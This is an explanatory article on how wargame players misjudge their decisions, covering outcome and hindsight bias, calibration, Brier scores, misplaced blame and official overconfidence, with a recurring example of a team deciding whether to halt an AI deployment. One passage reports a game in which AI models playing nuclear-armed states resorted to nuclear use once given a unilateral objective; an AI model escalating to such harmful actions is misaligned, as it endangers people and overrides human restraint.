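# Why wargame players misjudge the quality of their decisions, and how post-game memos reveal it

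## What makes a decision in a wargame good or bad?

In a wargame, people make decisions in a simulated conflict or crisis, see the results, and decide again. No real forces or systems take part. The modern form dates from Prussia in the 1820s. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017), an officer named von Reiswitz and his son wrote instructions there for representing tactical manoeuvres as a game. Armed forces, businesses, emergency services, universities and humanitarian organisations now use wargames to train people and examine plans.

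Wargame players make decisions under uncertainty, and in a single game they see only one of the many outcomes those decisions could have led to. Afterwards, they tend to judge their decisions by that outcome. One way to catch this mistake is a post-game memo, in which a player writes down what the team decided, why, and how good the reasoning was. (The term is not standard in wargaming, though written surveys and reviews are common.) Calling a player's judgement mistaken, however, requires a standard for decisions that does not depend on how the game came out.

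### How a wargame runs

There is no generally accepted definition of a wargame. The definition in NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Wargaming Handbook* has three parts: players make decisions, something makes those decisions difficult, and players must respond to the consequences. The difficulty, which wargamers call friction, can come from an opposing team, scarce resources, negotiation between players with different goals, or missing and contradictory information.

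A game begins with a sponsor, a person or organisation with a problem to explore or a skill to teach. Designers turn the problem into a scenario, which covers the background story, the opening situation and each team's powers. Players then take roles. *Wargame Pathologies* (Weuve, Perla and colleagues, 2004), a guide to the ways professional military games fail, uses the terms role, cell and side to describe a player's place in the game. One player might be the military liaison (a role) in the intelligence agency (a cell) of Blue (a side), with Red as the opponent and White as the control team.

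A wargame is played in turns, also called moves. Each turn, a team reads the latest information, argues about what to do, and submits its decision before time runs out. The adjudicator (a person, a panel, a rule set or a program) determines the result, and the next turn starts from the new situation.

Wargames differ in their adjudication, which is how they settle the results of players' decisions. In the most rigid games, a simulation or a set of mathematical tables settles each result. In free Kriegsspiel (German for "wargame"), an expert or a panel rules on it. In a matrix game, the players agree on how likely an action is to succeed. A seminar game has no formal ruling, only a structured discussion of likely consequences. Many tabletop exercises, which are discussion-based games that usually last a few hours, work in much the same way. The result players see is therefore always somebody's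 model of what would follow from their decision. NATO Allied Command Transformation wants players to find the rulings believable and relatively accurate, and warns that wargames are neither predictive nor reproducible.

After the last turn, players and staff hold an immediate group discussion called a hotwash. Many games add a written exit survey, partly because a few forceful people, or the native speakers in a multinational team, can dominate the discussion. Some sponsors also ask for an after-action review, a structured look at what people intended, what happened, why, and what to change. Analysts may write a report weeks later from notes taken during play and the players' own accounts, and the two can differ. In *After the Wargame*, a podcast episode from the American research organisation CNA, wargame designer Jeremy Sepinsky and analyst Robin Mays describe games on logistics, medical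 evacuation and disaster relief in which analysis of such notes revealed insights that the players had not readily seen.

Teaching games and analytic games look alike to players but serve different purposes. Francis McHugh wrote in 1966, in a passage the UK Ministry of Defence still quotes, that a game gives commanders either decision-making experience or decision-making information. A teaching game is meant to produce a better player, so the instructor needs to know whether a student reasoned well. An analytic game is meant to produce evidence about a plan or a problem, and a poor decision can be the most useful event in it because it exposes a gap in the plan.

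Success in a single play-through is very weak evidence that a strategy is good. A 2026 essay in War on the Rocks, an American outlet on defence and strategy, argues that analytic games should be treated as experiments, with controlled variables and many runs. The essay reports that most of the self-described analytic games its authors had reviewed did not adequately quantify statistical significance or run enough control baselines.

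Both kinds of game need players who are willing to make decisions. NATO Allied Command Transformation reports that some players refuse to make any decision because they fear being judged for making the wrong one. It proposes a "safe-to-fail" setting, in which players still try to decide well with the information they have and must explain their decisions.

### The choice and its result

Decision quality is how good a choice was given the information, options and values the player had at the time, regardless of the outcome. The decision theorist Ward Edwards wrote in 1984 that a decision is "a bet", and one judges a bet by its stakes and odds.

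Take a team in a game about advanced AI. A safety test on a new system has come back with a worrying result, and the team must decide whether to halt the system's deployment. It puts the chance that the system is dangerous at 20%. Halting costs 10 units either way, in delay and lost business. Not halting costs nothing if the system is safe and 100 if it is dangerous. The expected cost of an option is the sum of its possible costs, each multiplied by its probability:

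- Halt: 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 10 = 10
- Do not halt: 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 0 = 20

Halting is the better choice whenever the chance of danger is above 10%, the point at which the two expected losses are equal, so the team does not need to be sure of its 20% estimate. This calculation treats a loss of 100 as exactly ten times as bad as a loss of 10. If the team considers the larger loss even worse than that, it has more reason to halt.

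But four times in five the system will be safe, and the halt will look needless. Combining sound or unsound choices with good or bad results gives four cases. The names in quotation marks come from *Winning Isn't the Only Thing* (2026), a column by the statistician Mark Otto in Amstat News.

| | Good result | Bad result |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound choice: halt** | The system was dangerous. The team pays 10 and avoids 100. Chance: 20%. "Deserved win" | The system was safe. The team pays 10 for nothing. Chance: 80%. "Bad beat" |
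| **Unsound choice: do not halt** | The system was safe. The team pays nothing. Chance: 80%. "Dumb luck" | The system was dangerous. The team pays 100. Chance: 20%. "Just deserts" |

A reviewer who looks only at results will criticise the sound choice four times in five and praise the unsound one just as often. Psychologists call this outcome bias, and poker players call it "resulting". Otto thinks dumb luck is the most harmful of the four, because the team is rewarded before anyone notices the flaw in its process. The advantage of the better choice becomes clear only over many repetitions. A hundred teams that halt in this position lose 1,000 units in total, while a hundred that go ahead can expect to lose about 2,000.

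Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, describe two situations in which a result is fair evidence about a decision. The first is when the judge does not know what the decision maker knew. If a space shuttle explodes and nothing else is known, a badly made decision is a reasonable first guess. The second is when similar decisions lie ahead. Someone who draws cards from a deck of unknown make-up learns something about its proportion of red cards, but would learn nothing about it by drawing from an ordinary full deck and replacing each card. National Academies' *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026), a guide written largely for transport officials, therefore cites too strong a claim when it quotes management experts who call outcomes "irrelevant as a measure of decision quality".

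Both situations are different in a wargame. A judge who has a record of what the team knew, including the 20% and the reasons for it, has much less need to guess from the outcome. The designer also chooses what can happen, and may have decided before the first turn that the system would be dangerous because a safe one would make the game dull. If so, a team that concludes from the game that worrying tests usually mean danger has mistaken the designer's choice for evidence about real systems.

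### Two standards of quality

Decision analysis offers the most developed account of how to judge a decision without looking at its result. The Stanford engineer Ronald Howard named the discipline in the 1960s. OR/MS Today's *Engineering Good Decisions* (2026), a memoir by four of Howard's colleagues, traces it to a seminar at General Electric, where a participant asked whether Howard's teaching could help with a decision about nuclear waste. Howard held that a probability describes a person's state of knowledge. On that view, the team's 20% is meaningful even though nobody has tested this system.

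Carl Spetzler, who co-founded the consulting firm Strategic Decisions Group with Howard, turned the approach into a checklist. *Decision Quality* (Spetzler, Winter and Meyer, 2016) lists six requirements for a good decision: an appropriate frame, creative alternatives, relevant and reliable information, clear values and trade-offs, sound reasoning, and commitment to action. The firm's handout, *Requirements of Decision Quality* (2016), describes these as links in a chain, so a decision is no better than its weakest link.

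The halt example shows why the weakest link matters. The team's reasoning was sound, since 10 is less than 20. But suppose the team could have run a second test that cost 1 unit, never gave a wrong answer, and finished before deployment. Running it and halting only if the system proved dangerous would have an expected cost of 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 3. A team that never looked for a third option calculated correctly but considered too few options. A reviewer would also ask where the 20% came from, whether "halt or not" was the right question, and whose losses the 100 units counted. Commitment is the easiest link to satisfy in a game, since the team has to submit a move before the turn ends.

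Strategic Decisions Group's *Slider Scale for Decision Quality* (2016), a form for rating each link before deciding, defines 100% as the point where further improvement would not be worth the effort. So a team with twenty minutes to decide is not at fault for lacking an analysis that takes a week.

Values need particular care in a wargame because the designers usually supply them. The War on the Rocks essay describes a game in which AI models played two nuclear-armed states in a border dispute. The states avoided war in the first two versions. In the third, the designers gave one state the explicit objective of resolving the dispute on its own terms, and nuclear use followed. The essay does not claim to have isolated the cause, since each version was run only a few times. Still, anyone who calls that player's choice bad has to say whether it was bad by the goal on the role card or by the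 goals a real government would have.

The psychologists Gary Klein and Gerd Gigerenzer take a different approach. Klein has studied people who decide fast under pressure, such as firefighters and intensive-care staff, and found much to admire in their intuition. Gigerenzer argues in *The rationality wars* that the rationality of a way of deciding depends on how well it works in the world, not on whether it is internally consistent. Maximising expected utility (the general form of the expected-cost sum above) requires a problem that is well defined and that someone can compute. A product launch is not well defined, and chess is too complex to compute. In such cases people rely on heuristics, simple rules that ignore much of the available information, and many so-called biases turn out to be useful.

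The two camps therefore disagree about what an error is. Suppose the team's safety lead halts the deployment at once, on the rule "if a safety test fails, stop", and never mentions a probability. A decision analyst would find the reasoning link weak, even though the move was right. Gigerenzer would ask how well the rule performs across the cases where people use it. If one failed test in five signals real danger, following the rule loses 10 each time, while ignoring the test loses 20 on average, so the safety lead has made no error. If the tests start giving more false alarms and only one failure in twenty is real, ignoring them loses 5 on average, and the same rule becomes a mistake even though the safety lead's thinking hasn't changed.

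If a player accepts all the team's numbers but votes to deploy when those numbers favor not deploying, a decision analyst would call the vote an error regardless of the outcome. On Gigerenzer's view, the inconsistency alone proves little, because the numbers may have been unreliable.

Whether people look overconfident can depend on which questions they are asked. Collins explains in *Gerd Gigerenzer's Rationality for Mortals* that people asked to compare the latitudes of cities may use temperature as a clue. If the questioner has picked cities where that clue fails unusually often, people look overconfident. According to this argument, the overconfidence disappears when the cities are chosen at random. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, psychologists known for their research on biases, replied that it remains even in a representative sample. The argument about selection also applies to wargames,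 because designers like situations in which the obvious reading is wrong. A player whose instincts serve well at work may therefore look like a poor decision-maker in the game.

Kahneman and Klein later tried to find out where they differed. Kahneman wrote, in a comment published by Edge, that Klein "dislikes the very word 'bias'", yet in their 2009 paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, they agreed that how far to trust an intuition depends on how predictable the environment is and whether the person has had a chance to learn its regularities. A logistics officer in a game about resupply may meet both conditions. Probably no one does in the halt example, since hardly anyone has made that decision often enough, with clear enough feedback, to have learned from it.

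For rare and unfamiliar choices, the decision-analysis checklist seems the better default, as long as no one mistakes the 20% for a measured frequency. For quick, repeated choices in a familiar setting, a rule's track record should count for more than how tidy the reasoning is. Under either standard, the outcome of a single game isn't enough to show whether a decision was good.

### Calibration and the Brier score

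If the 20% describes what the team knew, no single ending can refute it, because both a dangerous system and a safe one are compatible with 20%. Many such statements together can be checked for calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the predicted events happen. A well-calibrated player who says "20%" on fifty occasions should see the event about ten times. Overconfidence means holding beliefs with more certainty than their accuracy warrants, and it shows up as a gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. Otto reminds readers in passing in an Amstat News column that "our" 90% intervals, which should contain the true value nine times in ten, were right only about 25% of the time.

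The Brier score turns the comparison into a number. It is the average, across all forecasts, of the squared difference between the stated probability p and the result o, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose five systems each fail a safety test, and one of them proves dangerous.

| Stated chance of danger | Calculation | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
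| 20% for every system | (4 × 0.04 + 0.64) / 5 | 0.16 |
| 0% for every system | (4 × 0 + 1) / 5 | 0.20 |
| 50% for every system | (5 × 0.25) / 5 | 0.25 |
| 90% for every system | (4 × 0.81 + 0.01) / 5 | 0.65 |
| 60% for the dangerous one, 10% for the rest | (4 × 0.01 + 0.16) / 5 | 0.04 |

Algebra explains the pattern. If danger turns up with frequency q and a player always estimates its probability as p, the average score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The first term is the penalty for poor calibration. It is zero when p equals q, so a player gains nothing by raising or lowering an honest estimate. The second term, 0.16 here, is the penalty for treating all the systems alike. Only a player who can tell the dangerous system from the others, as in the last row, can score below it.

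Scoring a single forecast repeats the mistake of judging by one outcome. On the dangerous system, a player who always says 90% scores 0.01 and a player who always says 20% scores 0.64, where lower is better, yet over all five systems the first player's score is four times worse. The Brier score also measures only the quality of beliefs, not of choices. Teams that put the danger at 20% and at 60% would both halt, and a perfectly calibrated player can still vote to deploy.

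In a wargame, the adjudicator usually decides whether a forecast event happened, which is recorded as 1 or 0. A player whose forecasts score well against a panel's rulings may be a good judge of the world, or may just have learned to predict the panel.

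## Why does the way a game ends change how players rate their choices?

Players who win a wargame tend to conclude that they decided well, and players who lose tend to look for something to blame. Two errors distort the way people look back on decisions. Outcome bias is judging a decision by its result, and hindsight bias is believing, after learning the result, that it was more predictable than it seemed beforehand.

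Suppose the team in the halt example stops the deployment and then learns that the system was safe. A player who still thinks 20% was the right estimate, but now calls the halt a poor decision, shows outcome bias. If the player instead says that anyone could have seen the system was safe, that is hindsight bias.

### When the weaker planners win

In *The post-mortem*, Jorit Wintjes describes a game in which the side with the poorer plans won. The game lasted three days at the service academy of a NATO member state, and players formed the staffs of army corps and their divisions. It was one of the Prussian-style Kriegsspiele that Wintjes runs for officers. In these games, the teams ideally sit in separate rooms and play in real time, while facilitators act as their subordinate commanders.

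Control of some heights decided the result. The winning side seized them on the second day, entrenched heavy artillery there, and held on through very heavy fighting on the third. It emerged only in the discussion afterwards that the divisional team that first occupied the heights had been unclear about its role. The corps staff above it had no idea that the heights were crucial. The losing side had known this since the end of the second day and had built its whole plan for the third around retaking them. The attempt failed partly because the losers did not concentrate their forces properly. Wintjes judged their planning and their reading of the battlefield significantly better than the winners'. The facilitators had to dampen the winners' enthusiasm and lift the losers' mood.

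This is one game, described by one of the people who ran it, so we can infer little from it about how often the weaker planners win. The losers also made a decision error by failing to concentrate their forces, and by the time they fully understood the value of the heights, the enemy already held them. Still, nobody could have learned from the final position that the winning corps staff had misread the battlefield. Wintjes has also repeatedly heard winners explain away flaws in their decision-making by saying "but in the end it worked out well".

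### Outcome bias in experiments

In their 1988 experiments, Baron and Hershey gave students all the relevant information the decision maker had, including the probabilities, and then told them the outcome. They did this so that students wouldn't need the outcome to guess what the decision maker had known.

In their first experiment, 20 students rated 15 medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). One case concerned a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. Each student read two versions of the case, one in which the operation succeeded and one in which the man died, with other cases in between. Across all such pairs, students rated the decision an average of 0.70 points higher when it ended well. They gave the successful version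 the higher rating in 44% of pairs and the failed version the higher rating in 9%, and rated the two equally in the rest. Many said they had remembered their earlier answer and repeated it, which would have made the effect look smaller.

Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether they should have taken the outcome into account. Seven said no and one was unsure. Four of the eight said they had not considered the outcome, but all four had rated the successful decisions higher on average.

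People rating a medical case may suspect that the doctor knew something more, so another experiment used gambles on a fair roulette wheel. A man could take $200 for certain or an 80% chance of $300, and forty students rated his choice on a scale from −30 to 30. The average rating for gambling was 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. Students also rated taking the $200 lower when the gamble would have won (9.3) than when it would have lost (15.1). A team that halts a deployment is in a similar position to the man who took the $200, because it may later learn that the system was safe and see what it gave up.

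The last experiment came closest to a practical decision about trust. Baron and Hershey asked 111 students whether they would let a classmate choose between two decks of cards on their behalf, with a red card winning $20 for each of them. One deck was ordinary, and the other was a "mystery deck" with an unknown share of red cards. In one version, the classmate drew from the mystery deck and then switched to the ordinary one. Switching makes more sense after a black card, which suggests that the mystery deck has few red ones, than after a red card. So a classmate who drew two black cards had decided better than one who drew two red cards. Yet after two wins, 13 students became more willing to let the classmate decide and 1 became less willing. After two losses, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

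Baron and Hershey suggest that judging decisions by their results is a useful rule that people apply even where it no longer fits. They also found some evidence that a result draws attention to the arguments that match it, so that a death on the operating table makes the 8% risk seem more important than it did before. But this pattern appeared in only some of their cases, so it cannot be the whole explanation. A few students treated luck as a personal trait, and one wrote that a good outcome "shows that the physician has good luck with his decisions".

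Twenty students are too few to estimate the size of an effect reliably. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case online with 692 people. They preregistered the study, publishing their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data. Each person saw only one version, so nobody could compare a success with a failure or repeat an earlier answer. This is also closer to a wargame, where players see one ending.

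The table shows the average ratings for the heart case on the scale from −3 to 3. Cohen's d is the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual ratings. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one.

| Study | Who decided | Operation succeeded | Operation failed | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baron and Hershey | Physician | 0.85 | −0.05 | 0.53 |
| Baron and Hershey | Patient | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.21 |
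| Aiyer and colleagues | Physician | 1.81 | 0.45 | 1.10 |
| Aiyer and colleagues | Patient | 1.76 | 0.90 | 0.77 |

The two sets of effect sizes are hard to compare because the study designs differ, but the effects are in the same direction and the later estimates are far more precise. The 44 people who said that outcomes should not count also showed outcome bias (d = 0.64).

That number, 44, doesn't fit well with the usual account of the bias, in which people fail to live up to their own standard. Nearly everyone asked in 1988 agreed that outcomes were irrelevant, but only about 6% did in 2023, when the average answer was above 4 on a scale where 5 meant that the outcome should definitely count. Most of the people asked in 2023 either held a different standard or understood the question differently.

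Aiyer and colleagues tested only one scenario. They also had no group that rated the decision without an outcome, so their results can't show whether success raises ratings or failure lowers them. Research with soldiers suggests that failure matters more. In *Either a medal or a corporal*, Lipshitz gave Israel Defense Forces officers four versions of one military case. The decision maker either obeyed orders or disobeyed them to take the better course, and each choice either succeeded or failed. The officers considered the successful decisions more justified. In *Hindsight wisdom*, Lipshitz and Barak used further military cases and found that bad outcomes affected officers' ratings more than good ones did.

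All these people were judging someone else's decisions. Aiyer and colleagues describe the 1988 experiments as also covering how people judge their own decisions, but Baron and Hershey wrote that they had not investigated this. They suspected that people who judge themselves by results become smug when they succeed and blame themselves when they fail. Wintjes's winners fit that description, but the players he heard blaming their luck do not.

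### Hindsight bias

Fischhoff, in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003), gave students in Israel a 150-word passage about a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal. The Gurkas were few but knew the mountains, while the British commanders had learned to fight on the plains. The students then estimated the probability of four outcomes: a British victory, a Gurka victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement, and a stalemate without one. Some had read only the passage, while others had also read a sentence that stated one of the four outcomes as fact.

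Students who did not know the result gave the British a 33.8% chance of winning on average, while those who read that the British had won gave 57.2%. Reading about a Gurka victory, which never happened, raised estimates of the Gurkas' chances from 21.3% to 38.4%. In all 24 of Fischhoff's comparisons, which covered four events, people who were told an outcome rated it more likely than people who were not, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

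The result also changed which facts seemed important. Students who read of a British victory gave more weight to a remark that British officers had "learned caution only after sharp reverses", and those who read of a Gurka victory gave it slightly less. This could easily happen in a hotwash. In the halt example, players knew when they decided that the system had failed a safety test and that such tests often give false alarms. If the system proves dangerous, the failed test becomes the obvious warning, but if it proves safe, players remember the false alarms.

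Fischhoff then asked other students to answer as they would have done without knowing the outcome. They still rated the outcome 9.2 points higher than students who really did not know it. Fischhoff concluded that people either do not notice the effect or cannot undo it. In a later experiment, however, reported in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, participants first rated the actual outcome at 58.85% with hindsight, then lowered it to 49.22% when asked to judge as if in foresight. That drop is as large as the classic bias, so some of the bias may come from how people understand the question.

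A study that Fischhoff ran with Ruth Beyth is closer to the players' situation than the one with strangers reading about an obscure war, because its participants made their own forecasts. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the USSR in 1972, people estimated how likely various events were, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, they tried to recall their estimates. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events they believed had not. A player who relies on memory after a game may misremember the team's 20% in the same way.

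FORRT, a network that promotes reproducible research, lists three replications of Fischhoff's 1975 paper *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, of which one succeeded and two failed. Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, tested 890 people and found a medium-sized effect (d = 0.60). Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, tested 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference between those who knew the outcome and those who did not. When they pooled all their comparisons, the effect was small (d = 0.12).

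Fischhoff's retrospective, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), cites evidence of the bias from a wide variety of experiments and real-world settings. He reports that warning people about it has no discernible effect. The bias seems well established, but its size in a wargame may differ from the 10.8 points.

### Are they the same error?

Hindsight bias could cause outcome bias. If a bad result makes the danger look obvious, the decision to run the risk looks worse too. Baron and Hershey tried to prevent this by fixing the probabilities, but outcomes still changed the ratings. They expected the two biases to often work together outside the laboratory.

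Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch (2015), in *Looking back on the London Olympics*, looked for both effects in judgements of a real event. About two weeks after the 2012 Games, they asked people in Britain and Germany how well the Games had gone, how foreseeable that had been, and how good the decision to choose London had been. They got usable answers from 282 people.

People who thought the Games had gone better also rated the decision more highly, with a correlation of 0.46 in the British sample and 0.36 in the German one. When the researchers analysed views of the Games together with how foreseeable a good result seemed, each had its own link with ratings of the decision. On four-point scales, a one-point better view of the Games went with a rating about 0.6 points higher in both countries. A one-point rise in foreseeability went with a rating 0.15 points higher in Britain and 0.23 points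 higher in Germany. The researchers found no sign that a better view of the Games raised ratings of the decision by making a good result seem more foreseeable.

If this holds for wargames, helping players remember the odds correctly wouldn't stop them from judging a decision by its outcome. A player could remember the 20% perfectly and still call the halt a mistake. But the Olympics study recorded opinions without varying the outcome, so it can't establish cause. Someone fond of London may have rated both the Games and the choice of city highly.

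Blank and colleagues also noticed that "decision" can mean either the process of choosing or the whole event, including its outcome. People ordinarily say it was a good decision to have the fish when the fish was delicious. In the survey, the items about whether the process was fair, transparent and well informed grouped together, but "overall, it was a good decision" did not group with them. This ambiguity may be why so many people in the 2023 replication thought the outcome should count. A player who says "halting was a bad decision" may also mean only "I wish we hadn't halted".

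### How much one result shows

Results are evidence, and a team that ignores them won't learn, but a single result is often much weaker evidence than it feels.

Suppose two players disagree about whether their team was right to halt. Halting is the better choice only if the probability of danger is above 10%. One player thinks 20% was the right estimate. The other thinks it should have been 5%, so the team should have gone ahead. Then the system turns out to be safe, and the second player claims to have been right all along.

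How far the result supports that claim depends on how likely each estimate made it. A safe system had a probability of 0.95 on the 5% estimate and 0.80 on the 20% estimate, a ratio of about 1.19. Someone who thought the two estimates equally plausible before the game should now favor the lower one by 54% to 46%, which reduces their overall estimate of the danger from 12.5% to 11.9%. That is still above the 10% threshold, so the team should halt again next time. The estimate would drop below the threshold only after five safe results in a row.

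A dangerous system would have been stronger evidence. Its probability was 20% on one estimate and 5% on the other, so it would have favored the 20% estimate by a ratio of 4 to 1. But even if 20% is correct, a dangerous system comes up only one time in five.

How many games would it take to settle the argument? Each result multiplies the odds between the two estimates, so it is easier to add up logarithms. If 20% is right, the average gain per independent run is:

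0.2 × ln(0.20/0.05) + 0.8 × ln(0.80/0.95) ≈ 0.14

The natural log of 20 is about 3.0, so starting from even odds, the evidence takes about 21 runs on average to reach odds of 20 to 1. Actual sequences vary a lot. The odds in favor of 20% are about 3 to 1 if 3 of the 21 systems prove dangerous, about 14 to 1 if 4 do, and about 65 to 1 if 5 do.

The runs also have to be independent. If the designer has written the same ending into every game, the endings from 21 groups of players show only what the script says, which one group's ending would also show.

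One result can give stronger evidence about which of two estimates was better when they are further apart. Suppose the second player had put the danger at 0.1%. If the system then proved dangerous, the odds would shift against that estimate by a factor of 0.20/0.001, or 200. A single event can therefore discredit an estimate close to zero.

People can also learn from a series of similar cases. Fischhoff imagines a judge who has seen four wars just like the one in Nepal, two of which the Gurkas won. After another Gurka victory, the judge can properly raise the estimate for the next such war above 50%. People can learn in this way and still show hindsight bias. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating*, a replication study, describes earlier work by Groß, Kreis, Blank and Pachur (2023), which found that people who learned the true values of some items misremembered their own earlier guesses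 as closer to the truth, but also made better guesses about new items. They had learned something real but mistakenly thought they had known it before.

A game can also teach players things that have nothing to do with who won. They may discover that a message takes two turns to arrive, or that nobody had the authority to order a second safety test. Baron and Hershey point out that the reasons to consider more options or gather more information are equally good whether things go well or badly. A bad result makes people notice them. In the halt example, the second safety test would have been worth running in either case, but a team that escapes harm may never ask about it.

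### Misplaced blame

After a bad ending, players also have to work out which of their decisions caused it. This is hard in a wargame because the effects of a choice may appear several turns later, mixed with the effects of other choices, including other people's. Computer scientists call this the credit assignment problem. For example, if a deployed system causes an accident on turn five, players are likely to argue about what they did on turn four, even though the decisive mistake may have been skipping the second test on turn two.

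*Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026) studied this in a naval computer game. Twenty-six people each played six games of up to seven minutes. Once a minute, the player chose how many of five aircraft to send to defend a carrier and how many to send against the enemy's. One AI adviser recommended a number for defence and another a number for attack. Neither adviser was always right, so players could do better by knowing when to overrule them.

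The score depended mainly on when players launched their defenders. Launching them late and a few at a time worked best, but the defence adviser's usual pattern was to send several at once as soon as the enemy arrived. The timing of the attack mattered less, yet after a bad game many players attacked later the next time and left their defence as it was. Parakh and Feigh conclude that these players had blamed the wrong part of their play.

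Players also became more cautious after heavy defeats than after clear wins, though the effect was modest (r = −0.30, p = 0.043). If we randomly pair a change of strategy after a heavy defeat with one after a clear win, the change after the defeat is more cautious about 30 percentage points more often than it is less cautious. With a looser definition of winning and losing, the difference was smaller and no longer statistically significant (r = −0.17, p = 0.135).

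The result about attack timing looks stronger but is very imprecise. Among players who kept the same defence after a bad game, Parakh and Feigh's statistical model estimates about 5.5 times as many changes among those who had attacked early as among those who had attacked late, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.2 to 25. The standard errors imply that the analysis covered only about 27 pairs of consecutive games, 13 of them after a bad result. The model also appears to compare raw counts, so some of the gap may reflect how many players had attacked early.

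The study has other limits. All 26 participants were video game players aged 18 to 39, and none of the games involved a team arguing about its next move. Parakh and Feigh inferred blame from what players did next. They also asked players about the advisers' mistakes after every game, but did not analyse those answers in the paper. The "best" strategy was the one that scored highest in these games, and nobody has proved it optimal. A player who attacked later may have been keeping aircraft back to defend the carrier, which is sensible even if it didn't address the main problem. The study makes it plausible that players misplace blame in games with delayed results, but it does not show how common this is.

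Players can also blame factors outside their own decisions. Wintjes has repeatedly seen participants complain about the facilitators' rulings or blame luck or the dice. The losing side is especially prone to this. Once the discussion turns to these complaints, players evaluate the simulation and stop examining how they made their decisions.

Sometimes the complaint is justified. Wintjes accepts that facilitators make mistakes in an intense game and wants them to be open about it. Others can also check a claim of bad luck against the odds. If an attack succeeds only on a five or a six, it will fail two times in three, and a player who ordered it knowing those odds can hardly blame bad luck. The player has a better case if the attack fails only on a one. In both cases, the quality of the decision depends on whether the attack was worth trying at those odds.

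Winners have as much reason as losers to consider how the dice affected the result, but success seems to make people see more skill. In a study by Aiyer and colleagues, people rated how responsible the physician or patient was for the decision to operate. Their ratings averaged 6.01 out of 7 after a success and 5.51 after a failure, even though the decision was the same and the raters had no stake in the result.

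The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied how professionals explain their failures. For his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock collected forecasts from political experts over many years and returned to them once the results were in. Experts whose predictions had failed seldom concluded that their view of the world was wrong. They had a range of defences, and most of them would sound familiar after a wargame:

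- The conditions for the prediction never came about. ("We said the blockade would work if the allies joined it.")
- Something from outside upset it. ("Nobody could have planned for that cyberattack.")
- It nearly came true. ("One more turn and they'd have surrendered.")
- It is still going to come true. ("The alliance will break up, just not this year.")
- The subject is too unpredictable for one failure to mean much.
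- It was the right mistake to make. ("Better to overestimate the threat than to miss it.")
- An unlikely event happened to occur.

Any of these defences can be true. A team that halts the deployment of a safe system can justifiably call it the right mistake, and unlikely events sometimes happen. Tetlock was suspicious because experts used the defences selectively. Experts whose forecasts had failed often said that they had almost been right, but those whose forecasts had come true rarely said that they had almost been wrong.

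Tetlock also tested whether the experts were consistent. Some had estimated in advance how likely each possible result would be if their own view was correct, and how likely if a rival view was. Those estimates determine how far a result should change someone's mind, by the same arithmetic that gave 1.19 and 4 in the halt example. Experts whose predictions had failed changed their minds much less than their own estimates required.

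## How overconfident are the people who play?

The experts who explained away their failed forecasts to Tetlock had also been too sure of those forecasts. The kinds of officers and officials who play professional wargames also tend to be overconfident, at least when they answer quickly. The largest body of evidence comes from *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman 2025), an article in the Texas National Security Review. Jeffrey Friedman, who studies national security decisions at Dartmouth College, collected 63,130 judgements from 1,894 officials between 2015 and 2023.

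### A survey of officials

The officials were studying at four colleges, including the NATO Defense College and the US National War College. Officers who reach the rank of colonel normally have to attend such a college. About three-quarters of the participants were serving officers, and the rest were civilians from foreign ministries, intelligence agencies and similar bodies. Each survey listed 30 to 40 statements, for example that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined, and asked participants to estimate the chance that each was true. In most cohorts more than 90% of the students took part, so the results don't come from a few keen volunteers.

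When the officials gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true 57% of the time. When they claimed certainty by answering 0% or 100%, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Friedman compared them with two groups from outside government. The table shows how often statements or predictions proved true at two levels of stated confidence.

| Stated chance | Officials | Online workers | Good Judgment Project |
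|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 55% | 55% | 75% |
| 95% | 62% | 55% | 85% |

The online workers took the same survey as one class at the National War College, so a career in national security seems to have done little to protect the officials from overconfidence. According to Dartmouth's *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials* (2025), Friedman has found similar biases among undergraduates, master's students and financial professionals. Forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a study open to the public, answered different and perhaps easier questions, so the gap between them and the officials is harder to interpret.

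The officials' average Brier score was 0.280, where lower is better. Anyone can score 0.250 by answering 50% every time, and 68% of the officials did worse than that. The statements they rated as more likely were true more often, so they did know something, but their excess certainty outweighed this advantage in their scores. For statements rated at 90% and true 57% of the time, the penalty for poor calibration is (0.90 − 0.57)², or about 0.109. Adding the unavoidable part, 0.57 × 0.43, brings the score to 0.354. If the officials had said 60% instead, they would have scored 0.246 on the same statements. Friedman calculates that 96% of them would have done better by being less certain about every statement.

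As with the city latitudes, the size of the gap depends partly on the choice of questions. Friedman found the same pattern in all nineteen cohorts and in almost any subset of the questions, so there is little doubt about the gap's direction. But the 33-point figure is specific to these surveys, so a reviewer can't simply subtract 33 points from a wargame player's stated confidence.

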